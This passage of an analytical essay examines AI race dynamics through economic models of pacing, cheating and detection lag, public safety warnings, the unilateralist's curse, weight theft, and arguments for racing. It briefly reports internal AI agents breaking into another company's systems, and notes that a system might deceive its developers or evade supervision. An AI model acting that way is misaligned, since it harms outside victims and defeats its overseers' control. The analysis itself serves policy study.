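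Suppose trust is about 8%. If the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units of time, the firms can stop together. If it is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, waiting for confirmation is too tempting and every equilibrium is an endless race. If it is shorter than 0.56 units, each firm is willing to stop first. Modestly better monitoring can therefore remove the only way of stopping, while much better monitoring can provide another. However, even instant news does not help in this example if trust is below about 5%.

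The result is a reason for caution about partial monitoring, but it applies only within a narrow range of trust and only when the news is conclusive. Evidence that one laboratory has closed would not be conclusive if its work could have moved elsewhere.

### Keeping development in step with safety research

A permanent stop is an extreme form of restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the same two economists published in September 2026, models firms that can change speed whenever they like. The paper followed Amodei's public call to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

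The model includes a *safety threshold*, the highest level of capability that existing safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1. *Racing* means developing at speed 1, and *pacing* means matching the threshold's speed, *g*. Both firms face a hazard λ whenever either is above the threshold, and no danger otherwise. Pausing does not remove the hazard until the threshold catches up, because the existing systems are too advanced for the available safety measures.

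If a firm has capability *A* and its rival has capability *B*, the firm earns profits at this rate:

exp(αA − βB)

Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. In the model, α is larger than β, so both firms' profits grow if they advance together. If the hazard is constant, two cutoffs determine which outcomes are possible.

**The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β).** Two firms that race together add 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than two firms that pace, and their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard is below this cutoff, racing is worth the risk to both firms, so lasting restraint is impossible.

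**The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α.** Suppose a firm at the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the firm slows to speed *g* until the rival catches up, it avoids the hazard during that time but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, slowing down is worthwhile even against such a rival.

| Hazard λ | Equilibria when firms can see each other's progress |
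|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is possible, and a policy of always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, an "effective hazard" replaces λ. This is the constant hazard at which an endless race from the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the growing hazard.

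Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. They can sustain it if each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever if the other breaks away. This threat works because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

If firms start at different points, the pacing equilibrium has the firm that is behind race until it catches up, while the leader may slow down or pause to let it. Two companies might accept this, but a state that sees its lead as protection against an enemy would find it much harder. The model is based on profits and does not include this security concern.

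### The longest lag that pacing can survive

The threat to resume racing works only if a firm finds out that its rival has cheated. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore adds a deployment lag, *L*, before a new internal system becomes visible to the rival. Until then, the system produces neither profit nor danger.

A cheat develops at speed 1 while its rival continues at speed *g*. By the time the rival notices, after a lag *L*, the cheat is ahead by *L*(1 − *g*). The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap, because both are now at full speed. A longer lag makes this lead larger, so between the two cutoffs, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than some maximum, *L\**.

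If α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, and firms discount future profits at a rate *r* = 3, the lower cutoff is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and the upper cutoff is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

One unit of time is the time a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability. Each added unit of capability multiplies the firm's own profits by about 7.4 and cuts its rival's by 63%. The rates *r* and λ are both per unit of time. With *r* = 3, a firm values profits one unit of time away at only 5% of the same profits today, which would be extraordinary impatience if a unit were a year. The example therefore shows how the mechanism works but does not predict how many months of secrecy a real agreement could survive.

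Pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 0.4 times the current rate of profit. Cheating is worth 1/(2 + λ) if the rival notices at once and 1/(1.5 + λ) if it never notices. With a lag of *L*, the value of cheating lies between these:

1/(1.5 + λ) − exp(−(1.5 + λ)L) × 0.5/((1.5 + λ)(2 + λ))

Setting this equal to 0.4 gives the longest lag:

L* = −ln(0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ))/(1.5 + λ)

| Hazard λ | Chance of disaster in one unit of time above the threshold | Value of cheating if noticed at once | Value of cheating if never noticed | Longest lag *L\** |
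|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | 0.417 | 0.526 | Pacing impossible |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 63% | 0.333 | 0.400 | No limit |

At a hazard of 0.7, pacing yields 0.4. A cheat gets 0.370 if its rival notices at once and 0.455 if the rival never notices. Cheating becomes more profitable than pacing once the rival takes longer than 0.20 to notice. With that lag, the cheat can build a lead of about 0.10 units, which makes its profits about 10% higher than if the two were level. At a hazard of 0.9, cheating is more profitable only once the lead reaches 0.30 units.

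If a racing firm took a year to add one unit of capability, the two lags would be about 10 weeks and 32 weeks. Secrecy is easier to tolerate when the danger is greater, because a firm that cheats also endangers itself. At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm gains nothing by cheating, even if nobody would ever detect it.

Near-human AI could make any given delay in detecting cheating more harmful, because automated research would let a cheater advance faster and build a larger lead before its rival notices.

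Faster safety research has the opposite effect. If *g* were 0.65 instead of 0.5, the upper cutoff would fall to 0.7, and at a hazard of 0.7 the lag would no longer have a limit. Firms that pace would give up less growth, so they would have less reason to cheat.

Restraint also has to begin early. Suppose two level firms can see each other's progress perfectly but have already raced past the threshold. At a hazard of 0.7, they pause under the pacing strategy only if they have been racing beyond the threshold for less than about 0.07 units of time. After that they do better to continue, because a pause would leave them exposed to the danger until safety research caught up, with no profit growth to compensate.

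A short lag does not guarantee restraint, because racing together is an equilibrium for every lag and every hazard in the model. If one firm races, its systems remain dangerous, so a rival that is level with it would lose profits by slowing down without becoming any safer. *L\** therefore shows when an agreement to pace could hold, but the firms still have to reach one.

### Danger before release

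The assumption that hidden systems are harmless until release fits near-human AI badly, because a project can use such a system for its own research long before selling it or showing it to anyone. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were internal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, on the risks of internal AI agents, but the paper's calculation leaves those risks out.

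This omission makes pacing look safer than it would be. In the version with a lag, two firms that keep their agreement hold their *released* systems at the safety threshold, but their internal systems are always ahead of it by gL. At the longest lags in the example, this gap is 0.10 units for a hazard of 0.7 and 0.30 units for a hazard of 0.9. If internal systems are dangerous, both firms are always above the threshold, even though neither has cheated. A safe agreement would have to limit what projects build and use internally.

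The omission also hides the risk of a disaster while a firm is cheating. If the hazard applied to internal systems, a cheating firm could cause a disaster before its rival noticed. At the longest lags in the table, the chance of this is 13% for a hazard of 0.7 and 42% for a hazard of 0.9. The rival's threat to race in response comes too late to prevent such a disaster.

Whether internal danger makes cheating more or less tempting depends on when the benefits arrive. If hidden systems were dangerous at once but brought no benefit until release, a cheating firm would bear the risk before it gained anything. At a hazard of 0.7 and a lag of 0.20, the value of cheating would fall from 0.40 to about 0.36, so pacing would be easier to sustain. But a near-human system can start helping its developer as soon as it works. If the benefits and the danger both begin with internal use, and only the rival's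 knowledge is delayed, the calculation gives the same values of *L\** as before. The limit on secrecy therefore holds even if hidden systems are dangerous, although the pacing firms' safety still depends on those systems being harmless.

*Racing to Ruin* makes a different simplification by assuming that all danger comes from development and ends when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that if existing systems remained dangerous, stopping would depend on how fast the danger was growing and no longer on how large it was. A severe but constant danger would not stop the race, because the firms would face it whether they continued or not. A higher level of danger throughout would even prolong the race, because firms already facing severe risk have little future left to protect. They call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It could apply to projects that already depend on internal systems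 they cannot fully control.

### Desperate laggards and final sprints

Even without an agreement, a state may delay using a risky technology because it may learn to use it safely by waiting. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states, one behind the other, that can each deploy such a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each knows how advanced the other is. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the state behind cuts corners on safety in the hope of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

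This differs from the basic race with public knowledge, where a small gap between the leaders was the most dangerous situation and a state that did not win at once had lost. When states can wait, one that catches up has a good chance of winning later with a safer version, so it has something to lose by gambling now. The danger therefore depends on both how far behind a state is and whether it thinks it still has time.

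*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (whose author is the economist David Tan) describes a race in which neither side believes it has time. Suppose a successful system is worth *V* to the faction that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs *I*, the system is safe with probability *p*, and a disaster costs each faction *D*. Then:

- the leader expects pV − (1 − p)D − I;
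- the follower expects −(1 − p)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a faction compares the two positions. With invented values of *V* = 10, *p* = 0.8, *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the leader expects −13 and the follower −20. Each faction therefore prefers to deploy first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Raising *D* to 1,000 changes the figures to −193 and −200, but the difference is still 7. Tan calls the range of conditions in which factions deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and this region grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

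If a faction also believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, a larger potential disaster makes it hurry more. In the example with *D* = 100, suppose it thinks the rival's system is only 70% likely to be safe. Following is then worth −30, so the advantage of deploying first rises from 7 to 17.

The size of the disaster cancels out only under the assumption that if one faction waits, the other deploys immediately at the same level of risk, so waiting doesn't reduce the risk. If a faction could get its rival to wait by visibly waiting itself, the risk would depend on its choice and the size of the disaster would matter again. This is why greater danger supports restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* but not in Tan's model. A race between secret projects is closer to Tan's model when neither project can show that it is holding back.

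Tan also argues that monitoring early in a race could reassure a leader that its rival was still far from being able to deploy, so the leader could take its time over safety. Near the end, monitoring could reveal that one faction was about to succeed, and the other might rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan proposes combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize, so that coming second is less of a disaster.

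### A rival's capability and a rival's restraint

Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that closely matched projects can be more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models hidden progress makes restraint harder. These findings are compatible because they concern different information. In the 2013 model, projects learn their rivals' capabilities once, then choose their precautions without seeing anyone else's. A project may discover that taking fewer precautions could win the race, but it cannot reward a rival for being careful. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped and can stop in return.

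Information about capability can also be evidence of restraint if it arrives regularly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms see each other's capability levels over time, but never each other's intentions. If a rival's levels rise no faster than the agreed speed, it has kept its word. A single leaked test result showing that a rival is only slightly behind may provoke a sprint, but other firms can't tell from it whether the rival is speeding up or slowing down.

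"More transparency" is therefore too vague a goal. Revealing that two hostile projects are level could increase the danger if there is no way to check what they do next, while frequent evidence that each is keeping to a limit could reduce it, even if the details of their systems stayed secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside examiners, called embedded evaluators, follow their internal research.

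Agreeing on restraint still requires some knowledge of capability, because the calculation of *L\** assumes that both firms know they are starting level. If one firm had a hidden lead at the start of an agreement, the other could pace faithfully and remain behind forever. Two secret projects would therefore need to reveal something about their capabilities before either could safely agree to pace. That disclosure might show that they were almost level, which in the 2013 model is when factions are most tempted to skimp on safety.

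## How secrecy affects warnings, safety judgments and theft

Projects sometimes reveal information about their work even without an agreement to slow down. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its system may want to warn the people who could be harmed, but its rivals will read the warning too. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing, which let a small group of firms use it to repair their systems. The announcement alerted defenders that they had to act, but also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model capable of this. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

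### Warnings that rivals can read

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer in this position. Laboratory A tests its system and sometimes finds proof of a hazard. It also knows whether it has made an important advance that a rival could still match. It can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning proves the hazard but does not directly reveal A's progress. Defenders respond, for example by patching software. The rival, laboratory B, then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up its next effort, a choice Ding calls "pursuit".

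B can still infer something about A's progress, because advanced projects make dangerous findings more often. Let *q* be the probability that a project with proof of a hazard is advanced. Speeding up is worth *v*_H to B if A is advanced and a smaller amount, *v*_L, if it is not. It costs B an amount *c*, plus *h* for the extra danger of hurrying when the hazard is real. B gains by speeding up only if it thinks the probability that A is advanced is at least:

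u = (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L)

Warnings sometimes lead to pursuit if *q* is higher than *u*, but never otherwise. In Ding's numerical example, *q* is 0.7, *v*_H is 10, *v*_L is 0, and *c* and *h* are both 3, so *u* is 0.6 and warnings can lead to pursuit.

Pursuit by B hurts A more if A is advanced, because A then has a lead to lose. In the example, the loss is 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for any other, so advanced laboratories stay silent more often. Suppose a warning benefits A by 4 before any losses are subtracted. If B sped up after every warning, only 44% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, too few to make pursuit worthwhile. In equilibrium, B speeds up after only some warnings, just often enough that 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories.

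If a warning is worth *b* to A, the probability of pursuit is *b*/*b*†, up to a maximum of 1. With *K*_H and *K*_L as A's losses from pursuit when it is advanced and when it is not:

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 3 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 2/0.1 = 6.6

When *b* is 4, B speeds up after 61% of warnings. A also has to pay to report, for example for independent checks, and this cost varies at random between 0 and 12. Among laboratories with proof of a hazard, 18% of the advanced ones issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others. If two laboratories had identical evidence and a reporting cost of 3, the advanced one would stay silent and the other would issue a warning.

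### Paying for warnings, or keeping them confidential

If a government rewards laboratories for warnings, they issue more of them, but B also speeds up more often after each one. The share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays at 60% as long as B's response is uncertain, so an official who checked only the number and quality of warnings would miss the faster race. The share rises somewhat if rivals differ in how much they lose by speeding up.

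In the example, the defensive response to a warning cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while B speeding up in pursuit adds 4. Warnings therefore reduce the overall risk if B speeds up after fewer than 75% of them.

| Reward for a warning | Chance that B speeds up after a warning | Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 38% | −0.039 |
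| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

In Ding's model, voluntary warnings always lower the accident risk if A gets no reward for them. A would suffer from an accident too, so it accepts the disadvantage of giving a warning only if it expects the defensive benefit to outweigh the danger from pursuit. This result does not hold if A gains in some other way, such as through publicity, so it would not have applied to Anthropic's announcement if that had really been marketing. It also does not hold if a warning protects A's own users while pursuit endangers outsiders whom A ignores.

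The benefit is small mainly because so few laboratories issue warnings. With no reward for warning, only about 4% of those with proof of a hazard do so. If all of them did and no rival reacted, the chance of an accident would fall by 0.6 percentage points, about thirty times as much. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because B would treat any warning as certain evidence of an advance. Ding considers this equilibrium fragile, since less advanced laboratories have the most to gain by warning.

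A confidential channel to defenders does better, even if it reaches fewer of them and a report therefore cuts the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3. With a reward of 3.25 for either kind of report, adding this channel lowers the chance that B pursues after a public warning from 61% to 8%. If B pursued more often, advanced laboratories would switch to the confidential channel, and B would then have no reason to pursue. With the channel, nearly a third of laboratories with proof report it, and the reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 points.

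With the same figures, compulsory publication would raise the chance of an accident by 0.2 points, because B would see every finding, 70% of them from advanced laboratories, and would always speed up. Compulsory confidential reports would lower the chance by 0.4 points, provided they never leaked.

There is some evidence for both sides of the model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds that firms in Project Glasswing roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed, relative to the Chinese and Russian firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. The fixes protect only users who install them, and the excluded countries may respond by building their own models. On pursuit, Ding reports that OpenAI began targeted work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that a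 developer may react to news of progress, but not that it reacts to safety warnings. Public records do not show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

The model may fit loss of control less well than it fits software flaws. Outsiders can patch a vulnerable program, but they can do little about a system that deceives its developers inside a laboratory. A warning about such a system would mainly help other projects with similar systems, and those are the rivals from whom the developer wants to hide its progress.

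The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's internal agents shows how an accident report can reveal a hidden capability. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July 2026 and that OpenAI identified its own models as the cause days later. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it wanted to help defenders and show what models could now do. OpenAI also disclosed, DW reported, that one of the models was unreleased and "even more capable" than its latest product. In this case the victim went public first, but a system that evaded supervision without leaving its developer's computers would leave no outside victim to report it.

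### Five projects judging the same danger

When projects keep such findings to themselves, each has to judge the danger mostly from its own evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that can arise when several parties can each take an action that affects everyone. In one example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one overestimates the benefits and goes ahead. The *unilateralist's curse* is the tendency for harmful actions to happen too often because the most optimistic party decides.

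Suppose five projects could each launch the same kind of AI system, which is in fact dangerous. Each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 = 41%

With ten projects it would be 65%. The curse arises even if every project wants only the common good, a point that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes about AI companies. Lower enmity would therefore not remove the curse.

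The danger depends heavily on how the projects decide and whether they make the same mistakes. The table shows the chance that a dangerous system is launched. In the middle column, a flaw in a widely used safety test misleads all five projects at once 5% of the time, and their remaining errors are independent. Each project still has a 10% chance of error overall.

| How the projects decide | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
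|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| All pool their evidence | 0.2% | 5.0% | 10% |
| Any project can veto | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

Pooling helps because independent errors tend to cancel out. The 0.2% figure applies if the projects' estimates scatter around the truth in a bell curve and the projects act on the average. If any project can veto a launch, an unsafe launch goes ahead only if all five are wrong.

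A veto creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken project can block a safe system. If each project has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is 41%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and a majority vote largely avoids both forms. For near-human AI, a mistaken delay is probably easier to correct than a mistaken launch, which favours the veto. But a project that is behind could also use a veto just to hold back the leader.

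Shared errors greatly weaken every form of joint decision, and there are reasons to expect such errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy. If projects use such models to check their systems, the checks may fail in the same cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) recommends that researchers favour safety techniques that are unlikely to fail in the same circumstances as the leading techniques.

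Secrecy could make projects' errors more independent if each project invented its own methods. However, projects that started from the same published research may share its flaws and be unable to discuss them with each other.

### Why secret projects cannot easily correct one another

Projects can make a joint decision only if they know who else could act. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different sources, and the suspension held until they settled safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. A project that nobody knows about can't take part in such an agreement.

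A project can also allow for the curse on its own by demanding stronger evidence of safety before it acts. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stronger in an example where an action is as likely to be good as bad and the typical error in judging it is 1 unit. With two agents, each should act only if it estimates a benefit above 0.54 units, and with four the threshold rises to 1 unit. But a project needs to know roughly how many others could act to calculate its threshold, and it may not know this if its rivals are secret.

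Sharing evidence has limits even without secrecy. People often still disagree after full discussion, and some findings are dangerous to publish. In a race, a rival may also use shared information to catch up. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research.

The evidence that becomes public may also be misleading. In Ding's model, more advanced laboratories withhold more of their findings, so outsiders see too few of the hazards that appear at the highest levels of capability. A project approaching those levels would learn less from others when it most needed their experience.

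A secret project has few people available to notice mistakes. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that only a few dozen people would judge whether the newest systems were trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Greater openness could put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into checking the safety case, the developer's argument that its system is acceptably safe. These are guesses, and extra reviewers would help less if they shared the same blind spots.

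An employee of a secret AI project who disagreed with colleagues might go public alone. A rule of deferring to the group would discourage this, but it would also have discouraged Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, since most colleagues with access to them presumably would not have done so. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the relevant group might include outsiders affected by the decision, many of whom would have supported Ellsberg. The same reply could justify a disclosure from a secret AI project, since a disaster would affect everyone.

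### What theft changes

Secrecy also depends on keeping thieves out. A system's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the system. *Superintelligence Strategy* identifies weights and research ideas as the most sensitive information in AI. A frontier system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stealing its weights could erase years of advantage and make racing worse.

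The basic race illustrates how theft could affect safety. With public knowledge and enmity at 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. If a theft cuts that lead from 0.6 to 0.2, the leader lowers its safety to 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 80%. If the leader does not notice the theft, it keeps its safety at 0.6, and the thief can win with a safety just under 0.4, which puts the risk slightly above 60%.

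Stolen weights don't come with the computers needed to run millions of copies, so a thief with little computing power would still be behind. But *Against racing to AGI* points out that operations less ambitious than stealing a complete system could also cost a developer much of its lead. Research ideas may be small enough for one employee to remember. Rivals can also train on a model's outputs, a technique called distillation. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

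Theft can add factions as well as bring existing ones closer together. In the unilateralist's curse example, adding a sixth project with the same 10% chance of error raises the chance of at least one mistake from 41% to 47%. If a thief published the weights, far more people could use the system, and nobody could reverse this.

A stolen system may also be more dangerous than the original. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* cites research in which a relatively small amount of further training removed them and left the system's abilities intact. Other safeguards, such as monitoring software, run separately, so a thief might not obtain them. The thief might also lack the developer's records of how the system misbehaved in tests. A faction could then have near-human AI without the caution its developer learned while building it.

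The evidence for these effects is still indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although leading companies had suffered other security breaches. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

Theft could weaken the case for racing if it were easy enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an American project to build superintelligence might gain little, because rivals could steal its results and keep pace, as Soviet spies helped their country do with the atomic bomb. This resembles Gan's finding that companies slow down when every discovery immediately reaches all of them. But a state would give up racing for this reason only if it expected theft to be rapid and nearly complete. A state that expected to lose only part of its lead might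 hurry to use the advantage while it lasted.

### Security that also prevents oversight

A secure lead gives a careful project time to work on safety. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, imagines that the final work on controlling a system takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the system is complete. A project with a rival close behind might have to skip that work or give up its lead. The same applies if a safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that even imperfect security can help, because it limits how many groups can steal the system.

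Strict security also slows safety work. Much of this research involves testing the newest models in many different ways, and each additional person with access creates another opportunity for theft. *Implications of the AI security gap* suggests that the restrictions might slow safety research even more than capabilities research. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that closing every route for espionage could take years and exclude much of the international talent that American companies depend on. A leading project that gained time through security might therefore lose some of it to delays in getting safety experiments approved.

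Secrecy can also hide misconduct. Leaders of a secret project might conceal a failed safety test or use their systems to gain political power, and few outsiders could find out. The AI Futures Project expects company leaders to tell the American president about the project. A president who already knew might treat an employee's warning as a betrayal rather than a reason to investigate. Secrecy might also fail against rival states, its main target, because their spies could learn about the project while the public knew nothing.

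Strong security can also worry rivals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether such security does harm by limiting what other countries can see. A rival that can't look inside a project can't tell whether the security protects a cautious developer's lead or hides a breach of an agreement.

### What to share and what to keep secret

Bostrom thinks sharing source code and scientific methods late in a race is risky, because it narrows the gap between competitors and makes one of them more likely to proceed without adequate safeguards. Sharing them early does less harm, since the information would probably spread before the critical stage anyway. But a project that can close itself off later gives its rivals little assurance that they will share in the benefits.

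Outside scrutiny may correct more mistakes about safety than about capability, because developers find out quickly if a system is less capable than they hoped but can go on believing it is safe until something goes wrong. Bostrom also suggests that outside researchers may care more about safety as a public good, because they have less to gain from making the system powerful. He favours openness about safety techniques. He also favours openness about a project's goals and governance, which could reassure rivals and make them less hostile. He thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may intensify the race.

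The AI Futures Project proposes keeping the weights secret but telling the public what the best internal systems can do. Developers would publish their safety cases and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. Such wide access would conflict with the strictest security. It would also reveal a great deal to competitors, but the group now believes competitors will race about as hard as they can anyway.

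Ding's model depends on the opposite assumption, that a rival plans to work below full speed and can accelerate. If every project were already at full speed, news of an advance could not make any of them faster, and openness would do much less harm. OpenAI's sudden effort on the Navier–Stokes problem suggests that developers still redirect people and computers when they hear of a rival's progress. Bostrom supports sharing safety techniques if this doesn't reveal too much else, but in Ding's model even a warning without technical details can reveal too much.

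## Strategic arguments about taking the lead, sabotage and war

A project that hides its methods and guards its weights is usually protecting a lead. Some writers argue that a careful country should race to gain one. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case in 2024, in *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence before China, and his argument has four premises:

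1. Someone will build superintelligence soon, whatever any one country does.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A careful leader can spend part of its lead on safety.
4. Victory by an authoritarian rival would be worse than the risks of racing.

The argument needs all four. If nobody else were going to build superintelligence, for example, a careful country could simply wait.

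### Will someone build it anyway?

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could prevent a race, because a country could gain too much by cheating. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could safely agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built more would still have faced retaliation. If both had cut their arsenals to zero, even a small secret stockpile would have been decisive. He thinks an AI treaty would be like an agreement to cut to zero, since a secret crash programme could win a decisive lead within months.

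This is a good reason to expect an agreement to be fragile, but it doesn't show that rivals will race whatever happens. *Against racing to AGI* points out that each country's choice depends partly on what the others do. A country that starts racing gives its rivals a reason to fear domination, and may convince them that restraint is hopeless. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, because the American bomb led the Soviet Union to build its own. If China is not yet racing, as Rendall and colleagues believe, an American race meant to counter China could cause China to start.

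It is easier to defend the weaker premise that no country can prevent superintelligence forever, because better algorithms will probably let people build it on widely available hardware eventually. But if superintelligence is coming eventually, having more time for safety research is a reason to delay it.

### How decisive a lead would be

*Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. The American-led coalition had weapons about 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks the leader could even disarm a nuclear power, by finding its submarines with better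 sensors and sabotaging its missiles with swarms of tiny drones.

However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon explains why disarming a nuclear power would be much harder. The attacker could not test its plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its bombs.

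Winning battles is also easier than controlling a country. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to secure the governments it wanted. A state might therefore need an enormous advantage to impose its will on China without causing morally unacceptable harm.

The size of the gap matters too. In the hypothetical scale of AI capability in *Against racing to AGI*, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. To dominate, the leader would have to get far ahead, while its rival could steal the leader's model weights, train on its models' outputs or attack its data centres.

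*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that AI could give a decisive advantage but argues that this is a reason not to race. If AI improves gradually, rivals can see the danger coming and either keep pace or interfere. A decisive advantage is therefore most likely after a very sudden jump in capability, which is also when developers would have the least time to learn how to control their systems. A system that could defeat any army would also be a mortal danger to its own developers if they lost control of it.

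Mateusz observes that an AI system might be able to destabilise civilisation without reliably delivering victory to either side, so the technology could be dangerous even if doubts about a decisive advantage are correct.

### Spending a lead on safety

The third premise bears most directly on loss of control. *Situational Awareness* suggests that developers might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or use much of their computing power for safety research. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be a year and a half ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a longer lead allows more safety, supports this reasoning.

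But a leader can use its lead to slow down only if it knows it has one. If its rival is a secret project, the leader may not know whether it is two years or two months ahead, and an undetected theft could already have shortened its lead. A government that assumes the worst would keep racing even if it were two years ahead.

The leading country might also choose to use its lead for something other than safety. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would treat safety as an important goal. They find that the Trump administration has pursued global dominance in AI and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would act as its developers intend.

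*Against racing to AGI* adds that much safety research consists of finding out when a system has become too dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and that such systems could soon do much of the research themselves. Both points have some merit, but they apply to technical work. AI cannot speed up lawmaking or treaty negotiations as much.

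A more basic problem, according to *The Manhattan Trap*, is that a long lead may provoke an attack. A rival that expects to lose has more reason to risk a strike before the leader finishes than one that still hopes to win. A close race is therefore the least likely to cause a war, but it leaves the leader no time to spare for safety.

Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. But China would have to trust a promise from a country that might soon be strong enough to break it. *Against racing to AGI* describes preventive war as especially plausible when a state cannot credibly commit not to use AI for domination.

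### When defeat looks worse than disaster

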